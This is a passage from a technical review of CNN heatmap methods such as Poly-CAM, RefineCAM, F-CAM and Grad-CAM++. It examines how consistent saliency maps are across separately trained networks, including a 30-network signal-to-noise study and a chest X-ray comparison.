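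Englebert and colleagues argue that such scores should never replace visual inspection, which they call the gold standard. Poly-CAM's maps do look impressive, such as one that picks out the spots on a spotted salamander. But the method sharpens a map by concentrating on whatever is most active within each region, so crisp detail is to be expected whether or not the network relied on it. The detail comes from the network, but its placement depends on the assumption that the strongest early activations in an important region are the ones that mattered.

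### RefineCAM: bright at every layer

In May 2026, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, proposed a simpler combination. RefineCAM computes a map at a shallow layer $l$ and at each deeper layer on a chosen list, stretches all of them to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$R^c_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}.$$

A pixel stays bright only if its value is high in every map. If a fence post has a value of 0.9 in the shallow map but 0.1 and 0.05 in two deeper ones, the product is 0.0045. The drawback is that a low value in one map can suppress a pixel that is bright in all the others, and Domeniconi and colleagues note that the method cannot recover a region that the original maps missed.

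They scored the maps with ARCC, their own measure, which rewards maps that rank pixels correctly by their effect on the prediction, highlight little of the image, and stay similar when everything outside the highlighted area is masked. To check the measure, they trained networks to recognise geometric shapes pasted onto busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. Because the background was unrelated to the class, they could assume that the correct heatmap covered only the shape. ARCC agreed with this standard better than the existing measures did.

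On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the average ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on a ResNet18, and from 0.47 to 0.65 on a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. The gains for LayerCAM on the same two networks were smaller, from 0.52 to 0.55 and from 0.58 to 0.64. RefineCAM improved the score in 13 of the 20 combinations of five methods and four networks. It did worst on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, where the score for Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.15 to 0.07.

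Two features of the test favoured RefineCAM. The unrefined maps came from the shallowest stage of each network, where such maps are noisiest, so the results do not show that RefineCAM beats an ordinary top-layer map. Multiplying maps also tends to shrink the highlighted area, which by itself raises the ARCC score.

Like LayerCAM, RefineCAM uses only the network itself and needs no extra training. Unlike LayerCAM, it assumes that real evidence appears at every layer it uses. This is plausible for the outline of an animal, but less so for a texture that becomes meaningful only when later layers combine it with its surroundings.

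### F-CAM: a decoder that learns to outline objects

For F-CAM, Belharbi and colleagues instead attached a decoder to the classifier. The decoder is a second network that uses features from several of the classifier's layers to build a map as large as the image. They first trained the classifier and froze its weights, then trained the decoder without any hand-drawn outlines.

The training labels came from the classifier's own coarse map. The map's brightest pixels served as examples of the object and its dimmest as examples of the background. Many of these labels would be wrong, so each training step used only one randomly chosen pixel of each kind.

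Two further terms told the decoder what objects usually look like. One penalised it for separating pixels that are close together and similar in colour. If $S_p$ is the decoder's foreground value at pixel $p$, and $W_{pq}$ is large when pixels $p$ and $q$ are near each other and alike, the penalty for the foreground map is

$$\sum_{p,q} W_{pq}\, S_p\,(1 - S_q).$$

One term is highest when one of two similar pixels counts as object and the other as background. The other term pushes both the object and the background to cover a large area, because class activation maps tend to highlight only an object's most distinctive parts.

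The next table shows how much each component contributed, starting from the original class activation map. The scores are averages over three types of network.

| Training of the decoder | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| No decoder | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Sampled pixels only | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| With size term | 80.0 | 63.1 |
| With colour term | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| With both terms | 86.5 | 70.6 |

The decoder also raised Grad-CAM's scores, from 68.2 to 87.4 on birds and from 61.2 to 69.8 on OpenImages. These are by far the largest localization gains of any method. On OpenImages, about half of the improvement in the table came from the assumptions about colour and size.

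However, F-CAM explains the classifier less well than a reader might expect from these numbers. The decoder learns where objects end, which may have little to do with what the classifier used. If a network recognised a bird by its beak, F-CAM would still tend to fill in the whole bird. The decoder also has one foreground map for all classes, so it cannot produce separate maps for a dog and a cat in the same photograph.

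Belharbi and colleagues chose their classifiers for how well they located objects, and some classified those objects poorly. The VGG16 behind one set of Grad-CAM maps identified only 24.8% of the bird species correctly, yet F-CAM located the bird in 87.5% of the photographs, so good outlines evidently don't require an accurate classifier.

*Region-CAM* (2025) describes a way to get boundaries from the classifier itself, by clustering the features of its shallow layers into small regions. This relies less on outside assumptions, but a boundary in the shallow features may still not have mattered for the class.

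### Do sharper maps still depend on the class?

When a photograph contains both a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "dog" should differ from the heatmap for "cat". Localization scores on photographs of single birds cannot test this, because a map that highlights whatever stands out will usually find the bird. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested for this difference on a VGG16. They suspected that methods using positive aggregation, which means removing negative gradients or taking absolute values before adding up the channels, would fail the test.

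Grad-CAM++ is the best-known example. It computes

$$L^c = \sum_k w^c_k A^k, \qquad w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$ is a coefficient for each cell. Every channel weight is now zero or positive, so no channel can count against the class. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the coefficients make no real difference and that the ReLU is what matters. It also warns that some software drops the negative gradients but still calls the method Grad-CAM.

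To measure class sensitivity, Khakzar and colleagues made heatmaps of each photograph for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They then computed the rank correlation between descriptions of the two heatmaps' edges and averaged it over the photographs. A lower correlation is better, since a value near 1 means that the heatmap hardly depends on the class.

Plain Grad-CAM at the last layer scored 0.03. The table shows three versions with positive aggregation at the last layer of each VGG16 block.

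| Block | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM with absolute values | Gradients without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

Positive aggregation alone weakened the maps' link to the class at the top layer, where the versions share the same grid. The finest Grad-CAM++ maps were also the least class-specific, but class-specificity did not fall steadily as the maps got finer, since block 4 scored better than the top layer.

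That low score is misleading, because the correlation is low whether each map follows its own class or both are arbitrary. Khakzar and colleagues also checked whether the brightest point of each map fell on the right object in photographs with objects of several classes. It did 74.1% of the time for plain Grad-CAM, 66.2% for top-layer Grad-CAM++, and 36.3% for Grad-CAM++ at block 4. When they instead used the map for the highest-scoring class to find every object in the photograph, block 4 scored 37.1%, so using the map for the right class had not improved its accuracy.

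### Why dropping negative gradients cleans up a map

Positive aggregation makes a map look better for much the same reason that it weakens the map's link to the class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and an early layer has 64 channels that are all equally active along the edges of both animals. Suppose also that the gradients of the cat logit vary across channels with a standard deviation of 10, around a mean of 1 on the cat and −1 on the dog.

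With an activation of 1 in every channel, the signed gradients add up to 64 on average for a cell on the cat and −64 for a cell on the dog. The final ReLU sets most of the dog's cells to zero. But if the channels vary independently, the total for each cell has a standard deviation of $10 \times \sqrt{64} = 80$, more than the cat's average of 64, so the cat looks badly speckled.

Suppose the negative gradients are now set to zero before adding. If the gradients follow a bell curve, the total averages about 289 on the cat, with a standard deviation of about 49, and about 225 on the dog. The speckle falls from 125% of the average to 17%, but the dog is now almost 80% as bright as the cat. A map for "dog" would look much the same, with the two values swapped. A plain wall, where no channel is active, would stay dark in both maps, so both would mostly show clean edges.

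Khakzar and colleagues also argued that people should not read early-layer maps as high-resolution explanations. But their experiment did not include plain Grad-CAM at the earlier blocks, so it cannot separate the effect of depth from that of dropping negative gradients there. It also predates LayerCAM. The closest version they tested sums the gradients at each location without the activations. Its correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 suggest that location-specific gradients keep some class information even at early layers, but LayerCAM multiplies these gradients by activations that are the same for every class.

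*Relevance-CAM* (2021) is more optimistic about intermediate layers. It attributes their noise to shattered gradients and replaces the gradients with relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn. The result depends heavily on the rule for dividing the score. When Khakzar and colleagues propagated relevance all the way to the pixels, a rule that favoured positive contributions as strongly as possible gave a class correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for a rule without that preference.

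### No comparison between retrained networks

The experiments with Poly-CAM, F-CAM and RefineCAM, and the tests of LayerCAM in the same papers, did not compare heatmaps from separately trained copies of the same network. Poly-CAM's maps changed little when Englebert and colleagues slightly perturbed the images. They also replaced trained weights with random ones, as did Khakzar and colleagues, but neither perturbing images nor randomizing weights involves a second trained network.

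Sharpening will probably preserve the variation between training runs or add to it. Poly-CAM and RefineCAM both multiply by the top-layer map, so if retraining moves the bright region in that map, the fine detail moves with it. Multiplication can also compound differences. If each of four maps varied by 20% at a given pixel from one training run to the next, and the variations were independent, their product would vary by $\sqrt{1.04^4 - 1}$, or about 41%. F-CAM adds a decoder, which introduces its own randomness, although the colour term may pull the outlines from different runs towards the same visible edges.

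When Khakzar and colleagues randomised the VGG16's weights, Grad-CAM++ maps changed less the earlier the layer they came from. A map that barely changes when the weights become random will probably change little after retraining too. Two networks that had learned to recognise an object in different ways could therefore produce nearly identical early-layer maps, because both maps trace the edges in the photograph.

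## Thirty networks trained from different starting weights

The most direct way to measure training noise is to train the same network many times and compare the heatmaps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, did this for eight kinds of heatmap, including Grad-CAM at the top layer and at an intermediate one. Top-layer maps varied least. Intermediate-layer maps varied more, and in some networks they were no more consistent than maps from methods that score individual pixels. The top-layer maps were much coarser, and a coarse grid can hide noise. The comparison therefore does not show that the features at the top of a network are more repeatable.

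### Explaining the data rather than the network

Woerl and colleagues were interested in classifiers as research tools. If a network can predict from a tissue sample whether a tumour will respond to a drug, its heatmap might show which features of the tissue to study. But if a second network trained on the same samples predicts just as well and highlights different features, at least one of the heatmaps is an incomplete guide to the tissue.

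Explaining why one particular network made a mistake is a different problem. One network may recognise a dog by its ears and another by its coat, and each heatmap can be correct about its own network. Woerl and her co-authors therefore conclude that the heatmaps need not be wrong but must sometimes be incomplete.

They used three architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) and two main collections of photographs, CIFAR10 and Imagenette, each with ten classes. CIFAR10's photographs are small. Imagenette's classes come from ImageNet and include churches, parachutes and English springer spaniels. They used the Imagenette photographs at 128×128 pixels. For each architecture and collection, they compared heatmaps from 30 networks that differed only in their starting weights and random batches. The 30 ResNet18s trained on Imagenette all reached 87.4% to 89.1% accuracy on the validation photographs,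 so a few badly trained networks cannot explain the differences between their heatmaps.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

For a given photograph, each of the $N = 30$ networks produces a heatmap. Write $S_{n,p}$ for the value of network $n$'s map at pixel $p$. The mean and variance across networks at that pixel are

$$\mu_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} S_{n,p}, \qquad \sigma_p^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \left(S_{n,p} - \mu_p\right)^2 .$$

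The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, divides the norm of the mean map by the norm of the standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_p \mu_p^2}{\sum_p \sigma_p^2}} .$$

At an SNR of 1, a single network's map typically differs from the mean map by as much as the mean map differs from a blank one. Woerl and colleagues calculated the SNR for each validation photograph and averaged the results.

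An SNR above 1 does not guarantee that networks agree on the most important area. The first section compared two maps of a cat photograph, one with 4 and 0.5 in the top row and the other with 1 and 3, and zeros elsewhere. The means in the top row are 2.5 and 1.75, and the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1.25. The SNR is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.5^2 + 1.75^2}}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.25^2}} = \frac{3.05}{1.95} \approx 1.56,$$

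even though the two maps have different brightest cells. The empty cells at the bottom add nothing to either norm, whereas they would raise the SSIM.

If maps from different networks have about the same norm, the average cosine similarity between two of them is roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps with the same pattern. An SNR of 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of 0.2, an SNR of 1 to 0.5, and an SNR of 2 to 0.8. This conversion follows from the definition and is not part of the published study.

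The SNR does not distinguish between kinds of noise, so fine speckle can lower it as much as a bright spot that moves from the dog's head to its tail. As a check, Woerl and her co-authors computed SSIM for only four photographs. The ranking of the methods was much the same, except that LIME did worse.

### Top-layer maps varied least

The table gives the average SNR for input gradients and for Grad-CAM at the two layers. In the ResNets, the intermediate layer was the second of the four stages.

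| Photographs and network | Input gradient | Intermediate-layer Grad-CAM | Top-layer Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, VGG19 | 0.585 | 0.748 | 1.370 |
| Imagenette, ResNet18 | 0.589 | 1.171 | 2.363 |
| Imagenette, ResNet101 | 0.444 | 1.253 | 3.171 |
| CIFAR10, VGG19 | 0.436 | 0.612 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.555 | 1.112 | 1.593 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet101 | 0.435 | 0.680 | 1.373 |

In every row, top-layer maps scored 1.3 to 2.5 times as high as intermediate-layer maps, which scored higher than input gradients. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, the three scores correspond to similarities of about 0.26, 0.58 and 0.85 between two networks.

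Intermediate-layer maps were much less consistent across architectures. On CIFAR10, two of the three scores were below 1, as was VGG19's score on Imagenette. Someone who uses an intermediate layer to get a sharper map may therefore get one that depends mostly on the training run.

None of the other five methods reached an SNR of 1 on any network. LIME, which hides random parts of the photograph and fits a simple model to the changes in the score, came closest, with 0.92 to 1.00 on Imagenette. SHAP, which credits each feature with its average contribution across many combinations of features, had the lowest SNRs, from 0.25 to 0.42 over both collections. Integrated gradients and DeepLift were mostly in between. Woerl and colleagues do not conclude that SHAP is a bad method. A method that accurately picks out the features each network uses may also make the differences between networks more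 visible.

Several of these methods beat intermediate-layer Grad-CAM in some networks. In the ResNet101s trained on CIFAR10, for instance, integrated gradients scored 0.744 and LIME 0.826, compared with 0.680 for the intermediate-layer maps.

SmoothGrad can make a heatmap look cleaner without making it more consistent between training runs. It adds random noise to several copies of a photograph and averages their heatmaps, which removes much of the speckle. In this study, it averaged integrated-gradients maps. On Imagenette, its SNR was 0.724 for VGG19, 0.681 for ResNet18 and 0.470 for ResNet101, compared with 0.725, 0.695 and 0.577 for integrated gradients alone. Smoothing helped on CIFAR10, most of all for ResNet101, where the SNR rose from 0.744 to 0.878. The comparison is rough because both methods are slow and were tested on fewer photographs, 50 for SmoothGrad and a tenth of the validation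 set for integrated gradients. Averaging over copies of a photograph doesn't change the network, so there was little reason to expect it to remove differences between networks.

Confident predictions did not always come with repeatable heatmaps either. Among the ResNet18s trained on Imagenette, the SNR of the input gradients differed between classes but was unrelated to how well the networks predicted each class.

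### One dog and two hand-picked networks

Woerl and colleagues illustrate these numbers with heatmaps of an English springer. For each method, they show the mean map over 30 networks beside the maps from two individual networks. The top-layer Grad-CAM maps vary visibly less than the others, but Woerl and colleagues judge that a reader could still draw different conclusions from the two networks. The intermediate-layer Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME maps differ strongly in structure.

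Woerl and her co-authors found this example by searching through photographs for large differences, and they picked the two networks by hand. Thirty networks form 435 pairs, so if only 1% of the pairs disagreed badly, an average photograph would still have about four such pairs. The example shows that equally trained networks can produce conflicting maps, but not that they often do. Woerl and her co-authors acknowledge this and describe their examples as counterexamples.

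Grad-CAM's average SNR covers the whole validation set, so it is much less vulnerable to selection bias. But it does not measure how often the bright area moves to a different part of the object. One could measure this by picking random pairs of networks and counting the photographs on which their brightest areas fall on different parts.

After viewing the maps from many networks in sequence, the researchers concluded that some of the variation came from networks relying on different features of the same class, and that the maps also contained varying amounts of background noise. This is plausible, but they based it on visual inspection. Confirming that the networks relied on different features would require a further test, such as hiding the ears in the photograph and measuring which networks' scores fell.

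### Starting weights explain only part of the noise

Because the 30 networks differed in both starting weights and batches, either could have caused the variation. To separate the two, Woerl and colleagues trained a set of ResNet18s that all started from the same weights. Their input gradients had an average SNR of 0.830, compared with 0.694 for networks with different starting weights. The highlighted features still varied from network to network.

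The starting weights account for about an eighth of the training noise, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The average squared norm of a map is the sum of a signal part, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and a noise part, $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so the noise share is $1/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. That share is 67% with different starting weights and 59% with the same ones. Fixing the starting weights removes 8 of the 67 percentage points, or about 12%. The estimate assumes that the shared starting weights were typical and that nothing else differed between the two sets.

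The second assumption may not hold across the whole study. The main table gives an SNR of 0.589 for the input gradients of ResNet18 on Imagenette, but the baseline in this test is 0.694. The paper does not explain this gap, which is nearly as large as the improvement from fixing the starting weights.

Training amplifies small differences, which would explain why fixing the starting weights helps so little. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single starting weight by about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, the smallest change the computer could represent, produced nearly as much variability between networks as all other sources combined. Rounding differences in low-level software could matter as much as choosing new starting weights. Two networks with the same starting weights will therefore diverge once anything else differs, including the order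 of the batches.

Accuracy shows a similar pattern. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that randomized the starting weights, the order of the data, and augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as mirroring). After four epochs, or passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when all three varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights did. Disturbing a network earlier in training also made its predictions differ more from those of an undisturbed copy.

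The contributions of different sources therefore do not add up to the total, as *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) also notes in its overview of earlier work. The 12% estimate, which is easy to misread, is the share of noise that disappeared when the starting weights were fixed and the batches still varied. If the batches were fixed and the starting weights varied, most of the noise would probably remain as well.

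Using the same starting weights for every run does not make heatmaps repeatable in practice. Fixing every source of randomness would reproduce the same network and heatmap, but this would only hide the problem, because the heatmap would still be one arbitrary map out of many.

### Depth, width and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues also tested whether their fast training schedule caused the noise. They had used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate that rises and then falls, so they trained 30 more ResNet18s with plain stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate that only fell. The SNR was 0.79, compared with 0.589 originally. They call the results similar, and noise still exceeded signal, but the new SNR is about a third higher. The choice of optimizer may affect the amount of noise, even if it does not cause it.

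Switching from batch normalization to instance normalization, which rescales each image's activations separately, made almost no difference (0.694 against 0.702). The VGG19s trained on Imagenette used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but their input gradients were about as noisy as the ResNets', so the ReLU's sharp corner is unlikely to be the main cause.

To test the effect of architecture, they trained small networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of simple images of clothing. The networks had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 channels, with and without ReLUs and max pooling. For each design, they trained 20 networks and measured the SNR of the input gradients.

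Wider networks were more repeatable, and deeper ones were less so. The SNR grew roughly with the square root of the number of channels, so quadrupling the channels would about double the SNR. This would be expected if each channel contributed its own error and the errors partly averaged out.

Nonlinearity had the largest effect. Adding either ReLUs or max pooling sharply reduced the SNR. The best scores came from very simple networks with neither. Training these networks is a convex problem, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. Even these networks varied a little, probably because training stopped before fully converging. The results could mean that training runs settle on different solutions or that nonlinear layers amplify small numerical differences, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

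The most repeatable networks in this test also have the least informative input gradients. Without ReLUs or max pooling, a network's logit is a linear function of the pixels, so the gradient for "shirt" is the same for every image. The gradient maps can therefore agree perfectly across training runs without explaining anything about a particular image.

These causal tests all used input gradients, and their results may not carry over to Grad-CAM. On Imagenette, going from ResNet18 to ResNet101 lowered the SNR of input gradients from 0.589 to 0.444, as the effect of depth would suggest, but raised the SNR of top-layer Grad-CAM from 2.363 to 3.171. On CIFAR10, the deeper network had the lower score for both. Width is one possible reason for the increase on Imagenette, since the last stage has 2,048 channels in a ResNet101 and only 512 in a ResNet18. Grad-CAM adds up all the channels, so errors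 in individual channels may cancel more fully in the wider network. Testing this for Grad-CAM would require networks that differ only in width or only in depth.

### Sixteen cells against 256

The calculations in the rest of this section address whether the top-layer maps scored higher because the features there are more repeatable or because the grid is coarser. These calculations are not from Woerl and colleagues.

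With the standard strides, a ResNet reduces a 128-pixel photograph to a 16×16 grid at the second stage and a 4×4 grid at the top. Each cell therefore covers 8×8 pixels in the intermediate-layer map and 32×32 pixels in the top-layer map. A bright spot that moves by 10 pixels usually lands in a different cell of the intermediate-layer map but may stay within the same cell of the top-layer map.

Averaging the intermediate-layer map over blocks of 4×4 cells would give it the same grid as the top-layer map. If the mean map is uniform within each block, the signal stays the same. How much the noise shrinks depends on the correlation between the errors of the 16 cells in a block. The earlier formula for averaging gradients over a grid applies here, with 16 cells instead of 49.

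If the errors are independent, averaging increases the SNR by a factor of 4, which would raise ResNet18's intermediate-layer SNR on Imagenette from 1.171 to about 4.7, twice the top-layer SNR of 2.363. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, and the intermediate-layer SNR would rise to 2.34, nearly matching the top layer. For ResNet101, the intermediate layer would match the top layer at a correlation of 0.1. If the errors are more strongly correlated than this, averaging would not make up the difference, and some of the top layer's advantage must come from something other than the grid.

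The true correlations could well be higher, because when a channel's weight is wrong, every cell where the channel is active shifts in the same direction, and neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the photograph. If the mean map contains fine detail, averaging would also weaken the signal as well as the noise. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

Grid size cannot be the only influence, because the two ResNets have the same grids but different scores. VGG19's last convolutional layer would have an 8×8 grid at this resolution, which may contribute to its lower top-layer score, but the main text does not specify which VGG19 layers the researchers used.

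CIFAR10 photographs are 32×32 pixels, and the main text does not make clear whether the networks received them at that size or enlarged to 128×128. A standard ResNet would reduce a 32×32 photograph to a single cell at its top layer. The Grad-CAM map would then contain no information about position, and its SNR would measure only how much the map's brightness varied between networks.

### What random maps would score

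An SNR of 1 is not a natural dividing line between mostly signal and mostly noise. If every cell in every network's map were an independent random number, the maps would contain no information about the photograph, but their SNR would still depend on whether they could have negative values.

| Random values in each cell | SNR |
|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on zero | 0.18 |
| The same, with negative values set to zero | 0.68 |
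| The same, with minus signs removed | 1.32 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.73 |

In the first case, positive and negative values cancel in the mean, but not completely with only 30 networks, which leaves an SNR of $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. In the last case, every cell has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.289$, so the SNR is 1.73. This constant brightness counts as signal. The middle two values come from the same calculation, using the mean and standard deviation of the altered bell curve. Having only 30 networks would raise the last three scores by less than 0.03.

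Stretching the maps to the size of the photograph inflates the score further, because interpolation averages neighbouring cells. A 4×4 map of uniform noise would score between 2.3 and 2.6 after bilinear interpolation, depending on how the software handles the edges. ResNet18's top-layer score on Imagenette is about the same.

Input gradients have both positive and negative values, so their scores of 0.44 to 0.59 are well above what noise centred on zero would produce. But an intermediate-layer Grad-CAM score of 1.171 is lower than that of uniform noise. The two scores are on different scales, so we cannot conclude from this that input gradients are more repeatable than Grad-CAM maps.

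Real Grad-CAM maps often have one bright area and little elsewhere, so chance alone would produce a lower SNR for them than for uniform noise. The chance SNR is roughly the mean of the values within a map divided by their standard deviation, which is high for a map that is bright almost everywhere and low for one with a single small bright spot. For example, if each network lit up one randomly chosen cell of a 4×4 grid and left the rest dark, the SNR would be only about 0.3.

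The main text does not specify whether the Grad-CAM maps kept the final ReLU or whether the researchers rescaled each network's map to a common range. Neither detail is in Wörl (2026), *Reliability of Neural Networks as Diagnostic Tools for Information Extraction*, the dissertation in which the study's first author reprints its results. Without the ReLU, the maps could have negative values, and their chance scores would be lower. If the maps were not rescaled, differences in brightness would count as noise even between maps with the same pattern, and rescaling might have raised the Grad-CAM scores. For example, if half the networks produced maps exactly twice as bright as the other half's, the SNR would be 3, although every network highlighted the same areas in the same proportions.

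The same problem affects a later comparison in the dissertation. Wörl trained 40 networks to predict satellite images of clouds from weather data and found that the SNR for humidity, temperature and cloud water often exceeded 2. She suggests that heatmaps may be more stable when a network predicts a quantity, as these networks do, than when it chooses between classes. But she took the absolute values of the gradients before comparing the networks, which would raise the SNR of Gaussian noise from 0.18 to 1.32. Much of the difference from the input gradients of the photograph classifiers could therefore come from this step. The cloud networks may still be more stable, since 2 is well above 1.32.

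### Separating resolution from stability

The simplest control would be to average each network's intermediate-layer map down to the 4×4 grid of the top-layer map and recalculate the SNR. This would require no further training, because Woerl and colleagues already had the networks. Both maps should stay on the 4×4 grid, because enlarging them would let interpolation affect the SNR again.

Averaging also raises the SNR expected by chance. Uniform noise on a 16×16 grid would go from 1.73 to 6.9 after averaging over blocks of 16 cells, so the comparison needs a baseline for each layer. As with SSIM, the baseline can be calculated from mismatched photographs, in this case as the SNR of a set of maps in which each network's map comes from a different, randomly chosen photograph. Subtracting each map's average first would remove the effect of general brightness, but not the effect of subjects being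 in the centre.

A second control would instead make the top-layer grid finer. A ResNet given 512-pixel photographs has a 16×16 grid at the top, the same size as the second stage's grid at 128 pixels. This would require training new networks on larger photographs, which might also change what they learn, so it would isolate the effect of grid size less well than averaging.

If the averaged intermediate-layer maps exceeded their baseline by as much as the top-layer maps exceeded theirs, the coarser grid would be enough to explain the top layer's advantage. Someone who needs a repeatable map could then use either the top layer or an averaged map from an earlier layer without losing anything. If the averaged maps exceeded their baseline by much less, the top layer's features would themselves be more repeatable, and a sharper map from an earlier layer would be substantially less repeatable.

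## Two networks reading the same chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared heatmaps from separately trained networks on two sets of chest X-rays. Grad-CAM fell short of their standard for repeatability on one set and met it on the other. However, the standard was poor, and the most repeatable method in the study produced similar maps even after random numbers replaced all the network's learned weights.

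### Two diseases and three classifiers

The first set has 10,675 X-rays. Some show a pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, with the trapped air outlined pixel by pixel. The second has 14,863 X-rays that show either pneumonia or a normal chest, with boxes drawn around the pneumonia. Arun and colleagues removed X-rays with other abnormalities, which probably made the second task easier than it would be in a hospital.

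For each disease, they trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet121, both standard image classifiers. The table gives each network's AUC on the test X-rays. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it.

| Network | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| First InceptionV3 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| Second InceptionV3 | 0.907 | 0.940 |
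| DenseNet121 | 0.909 | 0.927 |

They then made heatmaps with eight methods and measured repeatability by using SSIM to compare the maps from the two InceptionV3s. They also compared the first InceptionV3's maps with the DenseNet121's to see whether the maps stayed similar when the architecture changed.

The low baseline was a score of 0.5. For a high baseline, they trained pairs of networks on the outlines or boxes to locate the disease directly. U-Nets outlined the pneumothorax, and RetinaNets drew boxes around the pneumonia.

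The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2021 as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.

### Grad-CAM on either side of 0.5

Grad-CAM's average repeatability was below 0.5 for pneumothorax and above 0.5 for pneumonia. The preprint plots the scores without printing the averages, but its other results show that the pneumothorax average was at least 0.176, the lowest score of any method, and the pneumonia average was at most 0.802, the RetinaNets' score.

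XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients, scored highest of the saliency methods on both sets, with 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. It was the only one to beat either pair of localizers, and only for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, the two U-Nets scored 0.976.

Switching to a different architecture lowered the agreement of every method for pneumonia, but of only five of the eight methods for pneumothorax, not including Grad-CAM. For pneumothorax, training a second InceptionV3 therefore seems to have changed the Grad-CAM maps about as much as switching to a DenseNet121 did.

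The two U-Nets could get their high score of 0.976 even if they disagreed completely about a small pneumothorax. A pneumothorax often takes up a small part of the X-ray, and 822 of the 1,068 test X-rays had none. If both outputs are blank in 97.6% of the SSIM windows and the remaining windows score zero, the average is 0.976.

The U-Nets were not especially accurate either. Arun and colleagues scored localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it. The U-Net scored 0.404, compared with 0.224 for XRAI.

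It was also easier for the localizers to agree, because their training data marked where the disease was, while the classifiers learned only whether it was present. One classifier might detect a pneumothorax from the trapped air and another from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube often lies mostly outside the outlined area. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using a detection or segmentation network if the goal is to locate the disease, but such a network doesn't explain what a classifier relied on.

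### The score for unrelated X-rays

SSIM can be negative when one map gets brighter where the other gets darker, but Arun and colleagues assumed it runs from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 as the midpoint between similar and dissimilar. More importantly, smooth or partly empty maps score higher by chance, so no single baseline works for all eight methods.

The study contains a better baseline, although the researchers used it for another purpose. For each method, they took 50 random pairs of heatmaps from one trained network and averaged the SSIM across pairs. Since the two maps in a pair would normally come from different X-rays, the average shows roughly how similar a method's maps are when they have only the network in common.

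For Grad-CAM, the average similarity between maps of different patients was 0.435 for pneumothorax and 0.542 for pneumonia. The pneumonia maps could therefore pass the 0.5 baseline without being any more alike than maps of two different patients. The pneumothorax maps failed it, but they could have scored up to 0.065 above their average for different patients and still failed. Pneumonia maps resemble each other more in general, which may partly explain the difference between the two diseases and could alone have moved Grad-CAM from one side of 0.5 to the other.

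XRAI's lead also shrinks. For pneumothorax, its repeatability of 0.643 was only 0.012 above its average of 0.631 for random pairs. If the scores of individual pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.1, an average over 50 pairs would be uncertain by $0.1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.014$, more than the 0.012 difference. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, compared with 0.646 for random pairs, so the two networks did agree about individual patients.

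With SmoothGrad, two networks' maps of the same X-ray were less alike than random pairs of one network's maps of different X-rays. They scored lower by 0.176 to 0.314 on the pneumothorax set and by 0.270 to 0.315 on the pneumonia set. Each network's maps may share a texture, which would make random pairs from one network too strict a baseline. It would be fairer to compare against pairs of maps from different networks and different X-rays.

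### One pair of networks with the same starting point

All of these repeatability scores come from one pair of networks per disease. The study reports a standard deviation for each average, such as 0.092 for XRAI's 0.643, but this measures how much the score varied between X-rays, not how much the average would change with a different pair of networks. The significance tests have the same limitation, because testing more X-rays makes the result more precise only for those two networks.

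The difference between the diseases could therefore be due to chance. The two pneumothorax networks also differed more in accuracy: their AUCs were 0.018 apart, compared with 0.004 for pneumonia. Perhaps their maps differed more because one network had learned the task better. Ten networks per disease would give 45 pairs for each, enough to estimate how much the agreement varies and whether it depends on differences in accuracy.

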